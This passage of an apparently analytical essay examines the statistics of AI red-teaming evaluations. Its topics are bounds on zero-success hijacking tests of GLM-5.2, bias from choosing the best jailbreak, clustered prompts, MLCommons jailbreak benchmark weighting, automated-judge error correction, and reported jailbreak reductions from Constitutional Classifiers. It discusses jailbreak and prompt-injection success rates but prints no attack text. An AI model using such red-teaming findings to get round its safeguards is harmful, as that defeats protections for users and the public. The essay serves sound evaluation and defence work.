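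In its summary, published on 17 July, CAISI (2026) wrote that GLM-5.2 "appears potentially more robust" against hijacking and jailbreaking than the other Chinese downloadable models it had evaluated. In the assessment's section on agents, it made the slightly stronger claim that GLM-5.2 is "probably more robust" against hijacking than other downloadable models, Chinese or not. This cautious wording suits the evidence, and a ratio would have been undefined anyway, but neither phrase indicates how high the true success rate could be.

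### An upper bound when nothing succeeds

CAISI's chart of the public attacks uses standard errors as error bars. With no successes, the standard error is zero, so the bar has no length whether there were 12 attempts or 12 million. The cluster-robust formula has the same defect, because no result differs from the overall rate. The bootstrap has it too, because any sample drawn from a list of zeros contains only zeros.

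A better method looks for the true rates that could plausibly have produced no successes. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) uses logarithms to turn this into a rule of thumb. The first equation becomes n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications.

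| Independent attempts, all failed | Exact upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22.1% | 25% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 1,200 | 0.25% | 0.25% |

These bounds are one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end, which raises the upper limit to about 3.7/n. For 12 attempts, the exact two-sided limit is 26% and the Wilson limit is 24%.

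The formula works for any outcome that never occurred. In another part of the assessment, GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that involved developing software exploits. If the tasks were independent, its true refusal rate on such tasks could be as high as 26%.

### Twelve combinations or 1,200 runs

Suppose, for illustration, that CAISI ran each of the 12 combinations 100 times, for a total of 1,200 runs. If all the runs were independent, the upper bound on the hijacking rate would be 0.25%. If the 100 runs of each combination always had the same outcome, CAISI would have only 12 independent results, and the bound would be 22%, almost 90 times as high.

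A beta-binomial model covers the cases in between. It assumes that the success rates of the combinations follow a beta distribution with mean μ and strength s, where s = (1 − ICC)/ICC. The probability that all m runs of one combination fail is then

(1 − μ) × (1 − μs/(s + 1)) × … × (1 − μs/(s + m − 1))

Each failure lowers the model's estimate of the success rate for that combination, which makes the next failure more likely under the model and therefore weaker evidence. The upper bound is the value of μ at which there is a 5% chance of no successes in any of the 12 combinations. The next table compares this bound with the result of a simpler calculation, which divides 1,200 by the design effect and puts the quotient into the exact formula.

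| ICC | Bound from the beta-binomial model | Bound from the adjusted sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| 0.25 | 2.2% | 6.2% |
| 0.5 | 4.8% | 12% |
| 1 | 22% | 22% |

Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model or GEE over the adjusted sample size, but GEE can't produce a useful interval when every result is zero. The beta-binomial bound depends on the assumed distribution of success rates across combinations. If some combinations are invulnerable and the rest share one success rate, the bound at an ICC of 0.1 is 2.8%, close to the simpler calculation.

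The ICC can't be estimated from a test with no successes, because the variance between combinations and the variance within them are both zero, which makes the estimate zero divided by zero. Kaur's template allows an upper limit on the ICC in place of an estimate, and other models' results on the same test could provide one. A Bayesian version puts a prior on the ICC instead. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered tests, only a model of this kind gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size. With no successes in the data, though, the prior would largely determine the result.

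The bound also depends on what CAISI wants to claim. If the claim covers only the average over these 12 combinations, and the 100 runs of each are independent, the bound is 0.25% however much the combinations differ. A single combination could still have a rate of up to 3%. If the claim extends to other attacker tasks, even 12 may overstate the number of independent results, because each task appears three times. With four independent results, the bound would be 53%.

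### Picking the best attack

Real attackers will use whatever works best, so it makes sense to report the strongest of 31 attacks. But if a red team uses the same data to choose the attack and to score it, the reported rate will be too high on average. The winning attack may be strong, but it probably also had some luck. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, a study of how businesses choose between tested options, express this as an inequality:

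E[highest observed rate] ≥ highest true rate

Suppose 30 jailbreaks each have a true success rate of 10%, and a red team tries each on 30 requests. A typical jailbreak succeeds three times, but the best of the 30 succeeds 6.7 times on average, which the team would report as a 22% success rate. This calculation assumes the jailbreaks' results are independent. If they all face the same requests, they will tend to succeed and fail together, and the overestimate will be smaller.

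A team can remove this bias by choosing an attack on a separate development set and then scoring it on new data, so that luck on the development set doesn't affect the score. In the example, the expected score falls back to 10%. According to the review *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), an ordinary confidence interval computed from the new data keeps its coverage even if the team chose the attack informally.

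Splitting the data reduces precision. If the red team scored the attack on only 15 of the 30 requests, the standard error at a rate of 10% would rise from 5.5 to 7.7 percentage points. A small development set may also lead the team to choose the wrong attack. The test then correctly estimates the chosen attack's success rate but understates what an attacker with the best one could achieve.

For the public hijacking attacks, CAISI used a separate development set to choose one attack for each combination of model, attacker task and route. This prevents an upward bias in the rates for the models that those attacks hijacked. It matters less for GLM-5.2, because an observed rate of zero can't be too high. If all 31 attacks also failed against GLM-5.2 on the development set, CAISI's choice between them was arbitrary, and the test set would provide evidence about only one of the 31 attacks for each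 combination.

The chart of tailored attacks shows the best success rate found so far at each step of the search. That rate can't fall as the search continues, and it can rise partly through luck. CAISI doesn't mention using separate data to score those attacks.

CAISI also doesn't mention a development set for its test of malicious cyber requests. The test has 30 requests, and for each model CAISI reports results for the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. Unless it chose the jailbreaks on other data, the rates are probably too high, by amounts that vary between models. This bias would make the main finding for GLM-5.2 more convincing, because the model complied with few of the requests even with the selected jailbreak. That jailbreak also tended to make its answers less detailed.

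These results may not hold for later versions. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that simple techniques bypassed the safeguards of GLM-5.2's successor 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. They work at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, and tested safeguards against misuse, which are separate from resistance to hijacking.

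### How much a clean result should change one's mind

An upper bound shows which rates remain plausible. Kaur asks how far a clean result, meaning one with no harmful responses, should shift someone's beliefs. The calculation compares an unacceptable harm rate p with a lower, acceptable rate r × p. For n independent prompts, the likelihood ratio of a clean result is

[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n

Multiplying the prior odds of the unacceptable rate by this number gives the odds after the test. A ratio of 1 means the test provided no evidence, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence for the acceptable rate.

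AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Zero successful attacks on 520 prompts gives a likelihood ratio of 0.073 for a harm rate of 1% versus 0.5%, which reduces the odds of the higher rate by a factor of almost 14. For 0.1% versus 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, so the result hardly changes the odds.

Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds within a given testing budget. A clean result is the strongest evidence of safety that a fixed test can produce. Suppose the budget is 100,000 independent prompts and the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one. If the unacceptable rate is below about 0.0014%, even a clean result can't halve the odds of the unacceptable rate. Kaur concludes that developers need other kinds of evidence for harms this rare.

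Fairly small tests are useful for detecting higher harm rates. A model with a harm rate of 1% produces a clean result on 299 prompts with probability 0.99^299, or just under 5%. Kaur calls this probability the false-certification rate. Solving the upper-bound equation for n instead of p gives the number of prompts needed to keep it below 5%, which is 299 for a harm rate of 1% and 2,995 for a harm rate of 0.1%.

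The 5% is the probability that a model with a 1% harm rate produces a clean result on 299 prompts, not the probability that a model with a clean result is unsafe. Suppose half of all candidate models have a harm rate of 1% and half have a rate of 0.5%. Models with the 0.5% rate produce a clean result 22% of the time, so about 18% of the models that pass will have the 1% rate.

### When one failure outweighs a clean result

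With exactly one harmful response in n prompts, the likelihood ratio becomes

(1/r) × [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^(n − 1)

Kaur finds the harm rate at which this result is as informative as a clean one, though it usually points the other way. For small p, the logarithm of the clean result's ratio is about −np(1 − r), and the logarithm for one failure is about ln(1/r) − np(1 − r). They have equal size when

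p ≈ ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r))

With 520 prompts and r = 0.5, this rate is 0.13%, or one harmful response in 750. A single failure is stronger evidence than a clean result if the unacceptable rate is lower than that, and weaker evidence if it is higher. If the unacceptable rate is above about 0.27%, one failure is evidence in the model's favour. At an unacceptable rate of 1%, for example, we would expect about five harmful responses in 520, so a single one suggests that the true rate is lower.

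A reproducible failure also shows that the model is capable of the harmful behaviour, whatever its rate, but a test with no successful attacks cannot rule that capability out.

### Attacks that fail against every model

This assumes that the attacks succeed more often against unsafe models than against safe ones. Kaur describes an attack campaign that breaks unsafe models 90% of the time and safe ones 10% of the time. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed test choosing between harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need about 4,400 clean prompts to shift the odds as much. If the campaign broke safe models 85% of the time, its failure would reduce the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

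Public attacks may have the opposite weakness, failing against safe and unsafe models alike because developers already know about them. When CAISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new attacks did far better than the best existing one, and they also worked in three simulated settings they weren't designed for. CAISI also reports that in Gray Swan's prompt-injection competition, attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way around. Public attacks developed against weaker models could therefore fail against GLM-5.2 even if new attacks would succeed.

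Kaur's remedy is to run the same attacks on a model known to be vulnerable, as a positive control. The other models in CAISI's chart can serve as rough controls if the public attacks hijacked some of them. These controls would show that the attacks can work, but not how often they would work against a model like GLM-5.2, which resists the known attacks but may be vulnerable to new ones.

### Grouped prompts and the 299-prompt rule

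Kaur's calculations require approximately independent trials, and the paper acknowledges that grouping prompts makes a result of zero successful attacks more likely at any given harm rate. The beta-binomial model gives the size of this effect. Suppose a test has 300 prompts in 12 families of 25 variants, and the model's true harm rate is 1%.

| ICC within families | Chance of a clean result |
|---|---|
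| 0 | 4.9% |
| 0.1 | 23% |
| 0.25 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 63% |
| 1 | 89% |

Even with an ICC of 0.1, the false-certification rate is more than four times the intended 5%. Getting it below 5% would take 625 prompts, in 25 families of 25. If the red team kept its 12 families and only wrote more variants, it would need about 1,500 prompts.

Attempts can also depend on one another in ways that grouping the prompts doesn't reveal. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests that divide a dangerous task into stages and start an agent several times from the beginning of each stage. In one example with four stages, the agent fails all ten attempts at each stage. The developer wants 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task in use. The test supports this claim for up to 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent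 back to the start, but for only ten if the agent keeps its progress.

Both limits assume that an agent's chance of passing a stage never exceeds the chance in the test, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a two-stage example in which this assumption fails. Suppose every attempt succeeds in the 1% of campaigns that have a hidden condition, and every attempt fails in the rest. Tests of each stage in fresh campaigns would find a success rate of 1%. If attempts were independent, the chance of passing both stages in two attempts would be 0.01%. The actual chance is 1%, because both stages depend on the same condition.

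## The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark: averages over categories and errors by the judge

Attacks in the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark succeeded thousands of times, so the benchmark doesn't have the problem of zero successes. But its headline rates average over different models, hazards and attacks, so they depend on how each is weighted. They also depend on an automated judge that makes many mistakes.

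### Version 1.0

MLCommons introduced the benchmark as version 0.5 in October 2025 and released version 1.0 in 2026. Maple and colleagues tested eight downloadable models: three "accessible" ones with up to 31 billion parameters and five larger ones. Each model received all 264 base prompts (24 for each of 11 hazards), both as written and after attacks had rewritten them.

The judge is a group of language models that scores each response on two scales from 0 to 2. One measures whether the response treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and the other whether it gives practical help. For most hazards, a 2 on either scale makes the response unsafe, but for privacy and sexual content only the practical help scale counts.

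The resilience gap, which is how far attacks lower the rate of safe responses, fell from 19.8 percentage points for text models in version 0.5 to 7.57 points in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues warn that this fall doesn't show that models have become safer, because the models, prompts, attacks and judge all changed.

The researchers selected the prompts rather than sampling harmful requests at random. They first sent candidate prompts to 12 models and kept those that drew an unsafe response from at least two. Among these, they preferred prompts that most models had answered safely. Two reviewers then picked short, clear prompts that attacks could easily rewrite.

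Every prompt therefore had an unsafe rate of at least 17% in the screening, but the overall rate in the benchmark without attacks was only 11%. The change of models may explain part of the drop. Chance probably explains some of it too, because a prompt could pass the screening on two unsafe responses, or two mistakes by the judge, that happened by chance and did not recur.

### Twenty-four prompts per hazard

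Maple and colleagues publish no margins of error for their rates. They withhold each model's results for individual hazards because they accepted a member organisation's suggestion that results this sensitive need margins of error.

We can estimate rough margins for the pooled results. Without attacks, each hazard's rate comes from 192 responses (24 prompts sent to each of eight models). The 5.21% for child sexual exploitation is 10 unsafe responses out of 192. If the responses were independent, the Wilson interval would run from 2.9% to 9.3%. With an intra-cluster correlation of 0.25 between responses to the same prompt, it would run from 2.0% to 13.1%.

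Under attack, each hazard has about 2,100 responses, but they still come from the same 24 prompts.

### Ranking hazards by ratio or by difference

| Hazard | Unsafe, no attack | Unsafe, under attack | Ratio | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 4.9 | 14.2 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 2.8 | 9.6 |
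| Sex-related crimes | 7.29% | 16.87% | 2.3 | 9.6 |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85% | 20.45% | 2.3 | 11.6 |
| Defamation | 11.46% | 19.74% | 1.7 | 8.3 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | 1.6 | 8.6 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 1.2 | 4.1 |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 16.05% | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | 0.87 | −2.6 |

Violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons rank first and second by both ratio and difference. Child sexual exploitation is third by ratio and fifth by difference, and non-violent crimes are the reverse. Ranking by the rate under attack gives a completely different order, with intellectual property first and child sexual exploitation last.

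Ranking the hazards by ratio gives almost the same order as ranking them from the lowest rate without attacks to the highest, because the rates without attacks range from 2% to 20%, while those under attack are all between 15% and 23%. A hazard's position therefore depends mainly on its rate without attacks, which comes from far fewer responses than its rate under attack.

For violent crimes, that rate represents only three unsafe responses. With four, the ratio would have been 8 instead of 10.7, and with two it would have been 16, but the difference would have changed by only half a point either way.

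Maple and colleagues suggest that attacks have the largest effect on the hazards that models refuse most reliably, because there is more refusal behaviour to bypass. This is plausible, but the rates under attack would also move closer together if the judge wrongly flagged a similar share of attacked responses for every hazard.

### Why a rate can fall under attack

For sexual content, the unsafe rate was 20.31% without attacks and 17.67% with them. This drop of 2.64 points could be due to chance, because the rate without attacks has a standard error of 2.9 points even if all 192 responses were independent.

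Chance is not the only possible explanation, because three of the five larger models also had lower unsafe rates under attack across all hazards. A model may recognise a known jailbreak and refuse it, even though it would have answered the plain request. It may instead misunderstand the rewritten prompt and give a harmless answer, or give a harmful answer in a disguised form that the judge can't read. Maple and colleagues say their results don't distinguish between these explanations.

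They add that developers may train models to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, including harmless requests. Such a model would have a small or negative resilience gap but be less useful. Sending it harmless requests in the same formats would show whether it rejects them.

### Averages over prompts and over categories

An average over prompts counts every prompt equally, while an average over categories counts every category equally. When categories differ in size, the choice can determine which system looks safer. Suppose a test has 80 fraud prompts and 20 weapons prompts:

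| System | ASR, fraud | ASR, weapons | Average over prompts | Average over categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 40% | 16% | 25% |
| B | 20% | 10% | 18% | 15% |

System A is safer on average over prompts, and System B is safer on average over categories.

A more surprising reversal can occur when the systems face different mixes of attacks, as in a competition where people choose their own targets:

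| System | Successes, fraud | Successes, weapons | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 10 of 100 (10%) | 120 of 300 (40%) | 32.5% |
| D | 45 of 300 (15%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 23.8% |

System C has a lower attack success rate than System D in both categories but a higher rate overall, because most of the attempts against it were in the category that is harder to defend. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. If the two categories are weighted equally, System C's average is 25% and System D's is 32.5%, so System C has the lower rate, as it does in each category.

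The MLCommons benchmark avoids Simpson's paradox by sending the same prompts to every model. It also uses the same number of prompts for every hazard, so averaging over prompts gives the same result as averaging over hazards.

The overall gap still depends on the mix of models. The accessible models had an average gap of about 21 points, which implies that the larger models averaged slightly below zero, so the overall gap of 7.57 points is not typical of either group. MLCommons had aimed for five models of each size, but two dropped out when the company hosting them changed its service. With five of each and the same average for each size, the overall gap would have been about 10 points.

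The overall success rate also depends on the mix of attacks. Role-play attacks had an average success rate of 35.7%, while several other kinds averaged between 12% and 15%. Adding one more role-play attack with the same average rate would raise the overall rate under attack from 18.65% to 20.1%.

### Weights for severity or expected use

Equal weights treat unsafe sexual content and help with weapons of mass destruction as equally important. Maple and colleagues considered severity when they decided which results were safe to publish, but not when they calculated the average. Other weights are easy to apply:

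weighted rate = Σ (weight of hazard × rate for hazard), with weights that add up to 1

The next table applies two invented sets of weights to the published rates. The first gives violent crimes, indiscriminate weapons and child sexual exploitation three times the weight of the other categories. The second gives sexual content half the total weight, as if half of all harmful requests were for it, and divides the rest equally among the other categories.

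| Weights | No attack | Under attack | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 11.1% | 18.6% | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Triple for the three hazards | 8.4% | 17.9% | 9.5 | 2.1 |
| Half for sexual content | 15.2% | 18.2% | 3.0 | 1.2 |

An average weighted by use is easy to interpret because it estimates how often the system would respond unsafely to the harmful requests it actually receives. Chouldechova and colleagues add that this rate describes behaviour in typical use and doesn't show that a system is inherently more vulnerable to one risk than another. Attackers may also change what they ask for once they learn where a system is weak.

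Severity weights are better suited to a decision about harm, because one success with a weapons prompt could matter more than a thousand with sexual content prompts. But the weighted average is an index of harm, not the share of any real set of requests that would succeed, and people will disagree about the weights. Publishing the rate for each hazard lets readers apply their own weights.

Unequal weights also reduce precision. If every hazard's rate had the same standard error and the errors were independent, giving half the weight to one hazard would make the standard error of the average 1.7 times as large as with equal weights.

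### The excluded attack and the judge's mistakes

The benchmark includes twelve attacks, but its results cover only eleven. Maple and colleagues excluded the attack that represented "content framing and deception" because of a limitation in the judge, but they don't say what the limitation was. Including that attack would have put the overall rate under attack between 17.1% and 25.4%, depending on how often it really worked.

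The judge also makes mistakes on the other attacks. On 859 responses labelled by people, it missed 16.4% of those labelled unsafe and flagged 37.9% of those labelled safe. Maple and colleagues tuned it to miss few unsafe responses, which tends to produce more false alarms.

These error rates are themselves uncertain, because the 859 responses came from only 15 base prompts. Nine people labelled the first 40 responses, and one person labelled the rest. The set also contained no examples of two attacks that MLCommons added later.

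Two numbers describe a judge's errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that it counts as successful, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successful. On average,

observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that two equally safe systems can get different scores even when the judge is equally accurate on both. In their example, attacks succeed half the time against each system, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The observed rate is 0.46 for the first system and 0.60 for the second. These figures imply that the judge's TPR is 76% and its FPR 16% on the first system, compared with 90% and 30% on the second.

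The choice of judge can also reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which the attack success rates were 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a judge based on ChatGPT.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges' accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the kind of harm. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, their accuracy was often close to the 50% expected from guessing. But people labelled only responses that another automated judge had flagged, which left out most obvious refusals, so the four judges would probably be more accurate on the full set of responses from a typical test.

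In one of the study's comparisons, the attack with the highest reported success rate draws many responses and selects the most promising. Its rate became the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged responses that people considered harmful. This adjustment corrects for false alarms but not for successes that the judge missed.

### How a ratio of 17 becomes 4

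False positives distort ratios most when attacks rarely succeed. Suppose the rates of 0.5% and 8.5% from the prompt-injection competition were the true rates, and a judge had a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2% for both models.

| | Safer model | Weaker model | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.5% | 8.5% | 17 | 8.0 points |
| Observed | 2.4% | 9.5% | 3.9 | 7.0 points |

About four-fifths of the safer model's apparent successes are false positives. False positives add almost the same amount to both models' rates, so they largely cancel in the difference, and the observed difference is TPR − FPR, or 0.88, times the true one. They don't cancel in the ratio, which with this judge would on average be at most TPR/FPR, or 45, even if the safer model were perfectly safe.

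This matters for the MLCommons grades, most of which depend on a ratio. The benchmark divides a model's unsafe rate by that of a reference model, and a model with a ratio of 3 or more gets the grade "Poor". Maple and colleagues expect the division to cancel part of the judge's error. It would cancel all of the error if the judge only missed unsafe responses, but not if the judge also marks safe responses as unsafe.

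Suppose the true rates are 5% for the reference and 20% for another model, and the judge has a TPR of 83.6% and an FPR of 10%. The true ratio is 4, but the observed rates are 13.7% and 24.7%, a ratio of 1.8, which would improve the grade from "Poor" to "Fair". "Excellent" requires an unsafe rate of at most 0.1%, so even a perfectly safe model would be unlikely to get that grade if the judge wrongly flagged more than about 0.1% of responses.

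### The standard correction

If we know the judge's error rates, we can solve the formula for the true rate:

corrected rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. In the example above, it turns 2.4% and 9.5% back into 0.5% and 8.5%.

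In practice, people have to estimate the error rates by labelling a sample of responses, which adds uncertainty. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + θ² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

Here p is the observed rate from n attacks, θ is the corrected rate, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of failed and successful attacks that people labelled. The first term is the ordinary sampling error, and the other two come from uncertainty about the judge. Dividing by (TPR − FPR)² magnifies all three when the judge is poor.

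Suppose the red team makes 10,000 attacks on each model and people label 200 failed and 200 successful ones. If the judge's error rates were known exactly, the corrected 0.5% would have a standard error of 0.18 points. Estimating them raises it to 1.1 points, so the 95% interval runs from −1.7% to 2.7%. Almost all the extra uncertainty comes from the FPR. The judge flagged four of the 200 failed attacks, and one or two more or fewer would greatly change the corrected ratio:

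| Failed attacks flagged | FPR | Safer model | Weaker model | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 200 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 9.5% | 5.9 |
| 3 of 200 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 9.0% | 8.5 |
| 4 of 200 | 2.0% | 0.5% | 8.5% | 17 |
| 5 of 200 | 2.5% | −0.1% | 8.0% | undefined |

The difference is close to 8 points in every row. If the judge has the same error rates for both models, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 7.2 to 8.8 points, hardly wider than if those rates were known. The 95% interval for the ratio has no useful upper limit.

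More labels would help, but reducing the standard error of the FPR to 0.1 points would take nearly 20,000 labelled failures. Lee and colleagues also give a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between failed and successful attacks. For the safer model in this example, that means labelling about 18 failed attacks for every successful one.

The variance formula assumes independent results, so it needs adjusting when prompts come in groups. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, combined the correction with a cluster bootstrap. The researchers repeatedly resampled whole papers, drew new values for the judge's error rates and recalculated the corrected rate. A red team could do the same with base prompts or attackers instead of papers.

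### When the judge's error rates change

Applying the correction to the overall rate under attack in the MLCommons results gives (18.65% − 37.9%) / (83.6% − 37.9%), or −42%, which is impossible.

Even if every response had been safe, a judge with an FPR of 37.9% would have flagged about 38%. The MLCommons judge flagged only 18.65%, so its average FPR on the benchmark must have been much lower than on the labelled responses. Perhaps the benchmark contained more plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. Negative corrected rates can also result from too few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports several negative rates in a test where only three labels determined the estimated FPR. But MLCommons had hundreds of labels, so a mismatch between the two sets of responses is more likely.

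The FPR must also vary within the benchmark. Without attacks, the judge flagged only three of 192 responses about violent crimes, so it can't have wrongly flagged a large share of them.

Some of the resilience gap may come from the judge if its FPR is higher under attack. Suppose the true unsafe rate is 5% in both conditions and the TPR is 83.6%, but the FPR rises from 1% without attacks to 10% with them. The observed rates would be 5.1% and 13.7%, close to those for the child sexual exploitation category, even though the attacks had no effect. Nothing published shows that this happened, but Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's errors may differ between conditions.

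Lee and colleagues show that the correction works even when the labelled sample has a different true rate from the test, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when the error rates differ. In one case, two models answered biology questions and a third judged their answers. The first model was 4.8 points more accurate than the second, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49 points.

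The judge was much worse at assessing the first model (TPR − FPR of 0.09) than the second (0.38). Estimating the error rates separately for each model avoided a confident wrong answer, but the interval for the difference between the models then ran from −64 to +53 points.

Fiedler had more success with PPI++, a method that starts from the average of the human labels and refines it using the judge's verdicts. The method gives the verdicts less weight when they are less informative. On the biology questions, it identified the more accurate model but overstated the difference.

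All these methods need human labels for the responses whose scores they correct. For MLCommons, labelling 200 responses with attacks and 200 without for each of the eight models would take 3,200 labels, nearly four times as many as it had.

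## A safeguard's relative reduction and the decision to deploy

Developers who add a safeguard to a model usually report how far it lowers the attack success rate. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a safeguard that Anthropic developed for Claude. One language model checks what the user writes, another checks Claude's reply as it appears, and either can stop the conversation. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics.

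Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the classifiers reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, which means they blocked 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. With the classifiers, Claude also refused an additional 0.38% of users' conversations and cost 23.7% more to run. Anthropic has since replaced this safeguard, but the example shows that a developer deciding whether to deploy one needs to know the success rates, the added refusals and the running cost as well as the relative reduction.

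### The attacks behind the 95%

The test contained 5,681 attempts, all versions of only ten requests about chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues built the attempts by combining jailbreaking techniques and kept only those that worked on a version of Claude that hadn't been trained to refuse. This filter raises the success rate, so the 86% doesn't estimate how often jailbreaks in general succeed.

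They also tested a random tenth of the prompts from an earlier human red-teaming exercise on the prototype classifiers used in that exercise.

| Attacks | Without classifiers | With classifiers | Relative reduction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined techniques | 86% | 4.4% | 95% | 81.6 points |
| Human red teamers' prompts | 14% | 0.5% | 96% | 13.5 points |

The relative reductions are nearly equal, although the reductions in percentage points differ widely. But the prototype in the second row was impractical because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A classifier that blocked every conversation would reduce attack success by 100%, so a relative reduction means little without the refusal rate on ordinary traffic.

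The 4.4% also depends on what counts as a blocked attack, because a classifier may stop a reply after harmful content has appeared. In a separate check of about 10,000 replies, the system blocked 96.7%, but in 1.17% of attempts the block came too late. Counting those late blocks as failures would raise the failure rate from 3.3% to about 4.5%.

### Two reductions of 90%

Suppose one safeguard lowers an attack success rate from 40% to 4% and another lowers a rate from 1% to 0.1%. Both prevent 90% of successes. In 10,000 attempts, the numbers are:

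| Attack success rate | Successes without safeguard | Successes averted | Successes remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 4% | 4,000 | 3,600 | 400 |
| 1% to 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 10 |

A developer's decision to add the safeguard depends mainly on how many successful attacks it prevents, weighed against its drawbacks, while the decision to release the model depends on how many attacks still succeed. The first safeguard prevents 40 times as many successful attacks as the second but also leaves 40 times as many, and neither difference can be seen from the 90% figure.

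### Thirteen breaks against one

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer designs. The "exchange" classifier reads the prompt and the reply together, which makes coded language easier to recognise. The two-stage design screens every conversation with a classifier that uses little compute and sends only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. The production version replaces the first classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on Claude's internal activations.

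Red teamers received eight dangerous questions and earned money for attacks that worked on many of them. An attack counted as a high-risk break if it got answers to more than five questions, with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

| System | High-risk breaks | Queries | Breaks per million queries | Refusals | Computing overhead, old system = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
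| Earlier design | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Cunningham and colleagues report 2.2 times fewer breaks per query with the exchange classifier than with the earlier design, and Anthropic says it cut successful attempts "by more than half". The counts give a ratio of 2.1, but they are very small. The earlier design received about 75% of the queries to these two systems and had 13 of the 15 breaks. If both were equally robust, we would expect it to have about 11. An exact 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.5 to 19, which includes 1, or no improvement.

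The earlier design had 3.7 times as many breaks per query as the production version, with an interval for that ratio of 0.6 to 157. Even this interval is probably too narrow, since one skilled person can find several breaks. The researchers also changed the protected model, the rewards and half of the questions between campaigns, so the classifiers weren't the only difference.

The reduction in computation is much more certain. The production version adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run the model, about a thirtieth of what the earlier design added. It refuses less often than the earlier design but more often than the two intermediate ones.

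Anthropic describes the change in refusals as an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% came from a sample of 5,000 conversations, of which the original classifiers blocked about 19, and its Wilson interval is 0.24% to 0.59%. In the newer comparison, the earlier design refused 0.073% of traffic, and the drop from that rate is 32%. The right starting point depends on how closely the earlier design in the newer comparison matches the original.

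### How newer system cards report safeguards

The 95% figure doesn't measure the effect of repeated tries, but some newer documents include results for them. According to VentureBeat, safeguards in the computer-use test of Claude Opus 4.6 lowered the attack success rate within 200 tries from 78.6% to 57.1%, a relative reduction of 27%. These safeguards address a different kind of attack from the Constitutional Classifiers, so comparing the two reductions doesn't show which works better.

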